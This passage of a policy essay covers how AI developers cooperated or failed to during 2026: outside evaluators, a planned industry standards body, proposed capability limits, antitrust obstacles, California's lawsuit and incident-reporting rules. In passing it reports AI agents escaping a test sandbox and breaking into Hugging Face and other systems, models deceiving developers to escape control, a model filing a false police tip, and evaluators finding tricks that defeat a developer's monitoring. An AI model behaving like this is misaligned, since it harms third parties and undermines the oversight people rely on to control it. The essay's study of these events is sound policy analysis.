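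The arrangement still tends to reveal more than the company would by itself. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, which METR could read, Anthropic said it might plausibly have passed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used figures from that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Rivals who read METR's assessment learned how close Anthropic was to two, but could not check the evidence it had withheld.

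They also did not learn this until November. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February risk report came out on 8 May, and at that time METR expected Anthropic to revise the report's public version (METR, 2026). Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take four months. The two companies in the 2025 exercise published about a month after they finished testing, though they could have told each other the results at any time. All of these reports took much longer than Irregular's warning to OpenAI in July 2026, which took two days.

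Confidentiality makes the indirect channel possible but limits what rivals can learn through it. A developer can show METR an unreleased model because METR does not sell models and promises to protect what it sees. If METR told OpenAI about a weakness it had found in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic would have good reason to end METR's access, and other developers might do the same. In a direct exercise, by contrast, the rival does the testing and so learns the results immediately. Developers not taking part still have to wait for the report.

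An evaluator can, however, use what it learns at one company when it evaluates another. If METR finds a trick that defeats one developer's monitoring, it can try similar tricks at a second developer without saying where the idea came from. The second developer can then fix the weakness without learning anything about the first. This may be the most useful way evaluators connect rivals, but outsiders can hardly measure it, because neither developer would know it had happened.

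A dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI would not stop METR from working with both. The evaluators are more exposed to disputes with the companies they assess, and one began less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Six people from Apollo were to examine the training, testing and internal use of OpenAI's models. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted that scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

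EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Apollo and OpenAI may still agree on wider access, since the pilot has months to run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described the organisation's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

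## Did the companies cooperate more after the 2026 incidents?

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI had admitted eight weeks earlier that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He also said the three companies did not need an antitrust waiver.

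Google took part in those talks while still keeping its own break-ins from the public. It confirmed them three days after Lehane spoke, after a newspaper had got the story. It is not known whether Google had already told OpenAI and Anthropic, but companies can evidently discuss safety together for weeks without publicly disclosing their latest failures.

### An essay and a plan for a standards body

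Three days before Lehane's remarks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process that could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

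In July, Anthropic had stressed how its cases differed from OpenAI's. By September, its chief executive, Amodei, was describing a danger common to the whole industry. He warned against treating the attack as one company's failure and wrote that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. In terms of the earlier worked example, he was telling his rivals that q was high and C could be enormous.

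The essay set out three steps. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported the call for a slowdown in Amodei's essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published the essay.

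On 24 September, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

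According to 李's Chinese-language summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing of models before their release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments.

In the summer, each company disclosed what it thought it had to. Anthropic published a full transcript of one case, while Google stayed silent for weeks. Common reporting rules could fix this by defining what counts as an incident, so that the company concerned no longer decides. This would help rivals only if the Authority shared the lessons with them.

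The working group had not settled who would have to follow the rules. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough. The group was also divided over whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, and some members doubted that it has the resources to keep up.

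Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies also have not explained how the Authority would enforce anything. This may be the most important gap. The nuclear operators' institute had a government regulator behind it. Without government oversight, the Authority would begin in much the same position as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no such regulator.

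In September, the people under discussion to lead the planned certification body included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. One possible scientific adviser was Beth Barnes, who runs METR. METR already evaluates Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes would be advising a body that certifies organisations like her own. The three companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December, but their target extended into 2027.

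The White House arranged a separate voluntary accord, in which six AI companies committed on 29 September to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia at the White House meeting, and reports that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers companies that the planned Authority might not cover, but a developer could meet all three commitments without sharing any information with its rivals.

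The White House also took steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. Amodei (2026) welcomed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline would connect governments, not companies, but it could still carry a warning to Chinese developers, whom the Frontier Model Forum's channel does not reach.

### Limits on capability and a joint warning

On 30 November, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on the most advanced AI. Amodei's second essay outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and slower frontier development overall. He called for developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google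 DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree among themselves on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity indicates how well a model predicts text, and it is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually come next.

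Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting models by perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training could make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text, so the model could become more dangerous while staying under the limit.

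This exchange was more useful than the expressions of support in September. Within four days, one company had proposed a specific measure, and Kaplan had explained why he thought it was a poor one but still given rivals figures on Anthropic's models. The two companies have not agreed on a limit or on how to measure it, and each would still need a way to check the other's unreleased models.

On 5 December, the two companies disclosed in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already told the US government. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods, and they said the public faced no immediate threat. They also said they would move their own systems to newer encryption standards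 earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

To issue the joint statement, each company had to reveal to the other that its unreleased models could find such weaknesses, and had to give up sole credit for the discovery. The companies also agreed on what to keep secret, which mattered because one careless publication could have helped attackers everywhere.

Cooperation was easier here than after a break-in, because the weaknesses were in cryptography that other people had designed, so neither company had to admit a mistake, and both depend on secure communications. The April exchange on distillation was easy to arrange for similar reasons. The statement is good evidence that the two companies can coordinate an urgent disclosure, but it doesn't show that either would warn the other about a failure in its own safety work. The summer's break-ins contributed little to the statement, except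 perhaps by giving both companies recent practice in dealing with government officials and with each other.

### What was already under way

Hassabis proposed the standards body on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked and a week before OpenAI identified its models as the attackers. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had spent months discussing the idea with rival developers, the Trump administration and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year. So the launch date the three companies had in mind in September was, if anything, later than the one Hassabis wanted before the incidents became public.

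Hassabis's rivals were also receptive to his plan. By 16 July, he and Amodei both wanted a US-led body with international reach and disagreed mainly about the government's role, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model's release from the start. *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the plan. On the day of OpenAI's admission, Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) described the proposal as already gaining momentum. Two days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator of this kind.

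Developers also had a commercial reason to want one, since a company that could suddenly lose its best product would want predictable tests. In June the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call".

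Other safety arrangements predate the break-ins. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI assess early versions of their models before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside an earlier essay by Amodei, and became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the pressure for government intervention to April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

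The incidents also had little to do with the three companies' decision to do without government oversight. The companies had wanted a federally supervised body, but the White House's draft order didn't win enough support within the administration. 李 reports that the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, so they were negotiating partly because the government had asked them to.

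The incidents more plausibly changed the content of the plans. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that developers submit models for review up to 30 days before release, publish technical details and work with the new body on serious flaws found afterwards. He did not include incident reporting among these duties, but by September it was one of the planned Authority's main functions. A more detailed plan might have added it anyway, but two months of irregular disclosures had given the companies an obvious reason to include it.

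A review shortly before release would also have come too late to help Hugging Face, because the main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI was using internally. Amodei's September plan would address this by having evaluators examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents themselves. He named the attack as one of two things that had changed his mind, though his worry about AI that speeds up its own development was also a reason for the plan. Evaluators have been working inside Anthropic since October.

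The incidents may also have affected the timing of the talks. If the talks had been going on for "several weeks" by mid-September, they probably began in August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed break-ins. That timing would fit a response to either the incidents or the stalled White House order. 李 links the Hugging Face attack to the companies' growing urgency, but there is no public evidence that the talks depended on it.

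Public alarm rose after July, only partly because of the break-ins. A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone. In September, two researchers who had left Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned publicly that AI could kill people on a vast scale. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) attributes a new high in fears in November to a report that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own research.

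New incidents kept the subject in the news. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists an attempted hack of a US Education Department website by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's, and a false murder tip that one of Anthropic's models submitted to a police website in Philadelphia. OpenAI also delayed releasing a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns. The delay may have made the model safer, but it didn't require cooperation with rivals.

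Companies can also adopt similar safety practices without cooperating. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic benefits from having safety practices that attract recruits. Anthropic asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices attracted them, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's promise to admit outside evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, could be an example. Rivals that copy each other's safety practices to attract recruits are competing, even if the public benefits as much as it would from an agreement.

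The incidents alone evidently don't explain which companies chose to cooperate. Irregular's faulty test led models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to attack real systems, but only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the Authority, and Meta's chief executive opposed the government version. The difference may lie in the companies' commercial positions, since limits on the pace of development do more harm to a company that is trying to catch up than to one that is already ahead.

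### Objections and quarrels

Zuckerberg opposed new regulation but supported the accord at the White House, where he spoke of the need to build public confidence through several layers of auditing and controls. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". His company, Nvidia, sells the chips on which developers train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Trump dismissed such fears as a hoax the day before Lehane described the talks.

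Smaller developers have a different complaint. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. The working group's plans had already raised fears that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes how smaller companies had also felt excluded in August, when the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to discuss how to regulate frontier models.

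Hassabis's original plan addressed some of this criticism by including a majority of independent board members, seats for open-source representatives, and an exemption for models below the frontier. Keeping those features would weaken the charge that the Authority is a cartel. But if the three founders alone decide which models need testing, Gomez will have a good case, and companies like Hugging Face, the main victim of the summer's best-known incident, may have no say in the rules that result from it.

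Critics of self-regulation want more government involvement. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all. White House adviser David Sacks, by contrast, called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The companies are therefore accused of self-interest both when they ask for government control and when they plan to do without it.

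A former participant in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted that new organisations of this sort solve much, since companies and politicians sometimes create them to answer public concern. The Forum's history gives some reason for this doubt. Its founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised to support industry best practices and standards, yet three years later three of the Forum's four founders were planning another standards body.

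The companies also kept quarrelling, but as in 2025, a public dispute did not prevent OpenAI and Anthropic from working together on a specific problem. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly defended human control without naming Anthropic, and Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on cryptography.

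### Channels in June and December 2026

In the table, "operates" means that companies use or have used a channel, and "promised" means that they have announced or signed something they have not yet carried out.

| Channel | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Operates among six companies | Operates; extension to non-members promised |
| Exchange on distillation | Operates, according to press reports | Probably operates; results unknown |
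| Direct testing of a rival's models | One exercise, in 2025 | No second exercise published |
| Outside evaluators with internal access | Operates: METR has assessed four companies' internal models | Operates inside Anthropic; starting at OpenAI, where Apollo disputes the scope |
| Warnings through a shared testing supplier | No known use | Operated in July, without a formal arrangement; guidance on safer tests promised |
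| Government testing before release | Agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May | Operates |
| White House accord | Did not exist | Promised: six companies have signed |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Hassabis is privately seeking support for a standards body | Promised for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Agreed limits on capability or pace | Anthropic has called for a coordinated slowdown | Proposed; no agreement |
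| Joint disclosure of dangerous findings | No known case | Operated once, between OpenAI and Anthropic |

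## Does the law let rivals share, and does an incident make sharing riskier?

The capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November would require competitors to agree on when to hold models back, which American antitrust law may forbid. The warnings companies sent each other over the summer posed much less antitrust risk, because telling a rival that its tests are open to the internet does not restrict competition. But such a warning leaves a record of what the sender knew, which anyone who later sues the sender will want to see.

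### Sharing facts and agreeing to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, are "per se" violations, which courts treat as illegal whatever the reasons behind them. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", asking how much an agreement harms competition and whether it also has competitive benefits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

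Suppose a developer's agents escape a test through a flaw in Artifactory, and the developer tells a rival about the flaw. The rival can then fix its own copy, but it learns nothing about the developer's prices, customers or launch dates, so the two compete as hard as before. A court would apply the rule of reason and find little harm to competition.

The two agencies took this view of a similar exchange in 2014, when lawyers were advising companies not to warn competitors about hackers. In a joint statement, the agencies distinguished technical information about threats from information about prices, output or business plans. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes their conclusion that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

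Suppose two developers find that their new models can plan a serious cyberattack, and agree to delay releasing them for three months. Customers get less, as if two manufacturers had agreed to cut production, so a court might treat the agreement as a per se violation. Either developer could lawfully have waited alone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it would have risked losing customers to the other.

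Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to inferior work that endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies may trade competition for safety. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers.

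Some useful arrangements combine shared information with an agreement to delay public release. Just Security gives the example of releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first, which gives distillers less chance to copy it. If three companies have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one, so the restriction works only if all three adopt it. Similarly, several developers might want to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary testing that a recent executive order called for, but each might refuse to act alone for fear of falling behind.

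### How much antitrust law holds developers back

Developers' lawyers evidently take the risk seriously. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This fits the press reports of an exchange in April, which concerned detection. If Meserole is right, antitrust law was limiting cooperation even where the companies' interests were most closely aligned.

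Part of the problem is a lack of guidance. In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and they have not issued any for AI security. A company can ask either agency for an opinion in advance, but Just Security reports that the answer often takes months. An engineer who has just found a flaw may not call a rival if the call needs a long legal review, and a small company may not be able to afford the review.

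A new statement like the 2014 one would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. Congress dealt with the same gap in cybersecurity by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months after the 2014 statement.

The events of 2026 suggest that antitrust law is only one of several obstacles to sharing. Irregular's warning reached OpenAI within two days, and no antitrust rule prevented Google from publicly disclosing its own break-ins. Contributors to Just Security whose Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors of a proposed antitrust exemption concede that competition and personal rivalries may also keep developers apart. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, supports the exemption partly because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

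### The Banks and Schiff proposal

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed the exemption as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill on 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked (Congressional Record, 2026). Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar text in June (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI identified its models as the attackers, the sponsors introduced the proposal as a separate bill. Their announcement focused on foreign distillation and did not mention the break-in (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

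The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises a model in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- A model gives substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- A model disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
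- A model makes it substantially harder for the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- A model improves itself, or helps another AI system improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes.
- A model is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill applies during development and testing as well as after release, and its definition of loss of control includes deceptive or unauthorised behaviour by the model. So it would probably cover most of what OpenAI could have told its rivals about its agents in July. It is much less clear whether the Forum's agreement covers that information.

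Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks if they did so in good faith and for almost no other purpose. The recipient would need internal controls to keep its commercial teams from using the material. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had met these conditions.

Developers could also agree to delay or limit a model's development, testing or release. Before acting, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need its approval. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the arrangement would probably increase the risks overall, as a delay might if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

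The sponsors widened this part of the proposal over time. The June and 13 July versions allowed companies to exchange information to coordinate a delay, while the 23 July bill protects the agreement itself. The June version also required notice to the FTC, but the later versions dropped that requirement.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) states that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts stay illegal. But the sentence in the bill that rules these out covers only information exchange, not agreed delays. Companies that used an agreed delay to divide up a market would still struggle to prove that safety was their only purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the sentence to cover delays too.

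The proposal's place in the defence bill is uncertain. On 15 September Claims Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that legislators had added it to the bill, but gave any AI legislation slim odds of passing before the end of the year. Two days later Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured it earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

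In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill that the full House had passed with a Senate committee's version, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text. The separate bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that Congress had enacted the exemption in either form.

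### Who wants an exemption

Google was the only frontier developer among the 14 organisations that endorsed the bill in July. Lehane said in September that OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. He is probably right about a common method of sealing off tests, but his view is harder to reconcile with the capability limits that OpenAI proposed ten weeks later.

Amodei took the opposite view in September and asked for an exemption that would let rivals slow down together. Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the established companies work together. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust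 exemptions*). The administration also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley were blunter. Cruz accused AI executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status" and suggested that anyone about to destroy the world should stop. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) quotes both senators. They sit on the Judiciary Committee, which has the Banks and Schiff bill before it.

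These objections apply much more strongly to agreed delays than to shared warnings. A small developer loses nothing when Google tells OpenAI about an open internet connection, but it could suffer if the largest companies decided together when to release the next generation of models. The sponsors may have made the less controversial provision, on warnings, harder to pass by putting both in one bill.

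Most experts in the Chamber's survey opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One cited a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought guidance would be easier to withdraw once outdated. A third preferred regulation in advance, arguing that major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. If the government required every developer to wait, the companies would not need to agree on a delay among themselves.

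### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Neither guidance nor an exemption from antitrust law would have helped OpenAI against this suit.

To prove such a claim, a plaintiff has to show what the company knew beforehand, and OpenAI has published much of this. In its technical report, OpenAI gives the dates of the warnings that preceded the attack, including the alert of 27 June, and admits that it could have responded to some of them earlier. That admission might be the most useful sentence for the state, because courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it.

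California could probably have obtained the underlying records anyway, since each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. But a log of alerts does not contain OpenAI's judgement about what it should have done, and a plaintiff who has read the report knows which logs to ask for. American courts usually stop plaintiffs from using later repairs as proof of carelessness, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. That protection often does not cover the analysis behind the repair, which is what a rival would most like to read.

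A judge can also order two rivals to hand over a private warning that one sent the other, even if they agreed to keep it confidential. If the recipient does nothing and its own model then causes the same harm, it can no longer say that it did not know. Cautious lawyers on both sides may therefore prefer that engineers don't write to each other at all.

OpenAI published its report almost three months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot have influenced it. State attorneys general had already told the company to preserve documents, so the prospect of legal trouble did not stop it from publishing. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors. The agreements limit publication, which could reflect a lawyer's concern about evidence or a wish to protect trade secrets.

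How much the suit discourages other developers will depend on what they think provoked it. Hugging Face had made the attack public and gone to the police, so OpenAI would probably have faced legal action even if it had published nothing more. Developers that see this have little reason to hide an incident that is already known, but more reason to keep quiet about one that no outsider has noticed, like the break-ins Anthropic found in its own records.

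### When lawyers run the investigation

After a serious incident, companies often put lawyers in charge of the investigation. Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential requests for legal advice out of court, and the work-product doctrine protects much of what lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so OpenAI could not hide the alert of 27 June by describing it to a lawyer. It might be able to protect a lawyer's account of why staff misread the alert.

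A company risks losing the protection if it uses the findings too widely. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, the bank's law firm had the security company Mandiant report on the causes. A federal court later ordered the bank to give the report to customers suing it, partly because the bank would have commissioned something similar for ordinary business reasons. Capital One had also passed the report to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant.

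*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on more than sixty interviews, describes how companies adapt to this risk. Lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, sometimes told them to write no report at all, and restricted who could see the findings. If a company's own engineers cannot read the explanation of a failure, its competitors are even less likely to learn from it. Companies with a shared legal interest can sometimes exchange privileged material, but a general wish to make AI safer may not count as one.

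OpenAI and Anthropic were more open in 2026, when they invited outside researchers to investigate and publish. A company would find it hard to claim privilege over work it always meant to be public. But it can also run a private inquiry for its lawyers and keep the most damaging questions there. The events OpenAI excluded from its public investigation bear on whether the attack was foreseeable, but it is not known whether lawyers asked for those limits.

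### What developers must report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. State officials nevertheless said OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

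The attack fell below the threshold because nobody died or was injured and the harm was not catastrophic. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, even if no one is hurt, but it excludes evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI's test fell under this exclusion. The exclusion makes sense for tests that stay contained, because developers try to provoke bad behaviour every day, but it makes much less sense once the model has broken into another company.

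Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but the work is not finished. Legislators had softened it under industry pressure before the governor signed it. Even a report under SB 53 would have gone to the state, not to the public or other developers.

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union. Neither side appears to have published the notice, so outsiders cannot compare it with what OpenAI told the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic's search, but there is no sign that the EU notice reached any rival.

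### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI recommends seven changes to US state and EU rules, most of which address something that went wrong in 2026. They include extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a rule, Google would have had to report its three break-ins even though Gemini stopped by itself and did no harm.

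Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. According to the brief, the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. If the law required an investigation, a regulator could decide which weeks the investigators examined.

Two of the recommendations concern evidence. One would require developers to make their agents easier to identify, which could have spared Hugging Face several days of not knowing who had attacked it. The other would specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that contained its January case, and a later search could not have found the case if those records had been deleted.

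GovAI also proposes trials of safe harbours, legal rules that would protect companies that report early and candidly. A safe harbour could, for example, stop plaintiffs from using a report in court while letting them prove the same facts from other evidence. If the protection were too broad, a careless developer could escape responsibility by reporting quickly, but if it were too narrow, lawyers would continue to advise companies not to report.

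The final recommendation would help rivals the most. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, someone would check that they did, and someone would share the lessons with the whole industry, which nobody in nuclear power had the job of doing before Three Mile Island.

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed piloting something similar between countries at a meeting on frontier AI safety with the European Commission and other governments. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to share, then test secure ways of exchanging the information before considering a wider system. Wong compared this to aviation, where authorities study near misses as well as accidents.

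The pilot could also gather information from companies and governments that use frontier models. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers, while users run into serious failures that no rule requires anyone to report. In 2026 the victims, a government tester and outside researchers all found things that developers had missed. But the countries would exchange information with each other, and developers would benefit only if governments passed the lessons on.

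### Would reporting duties replace voluntary sharing?

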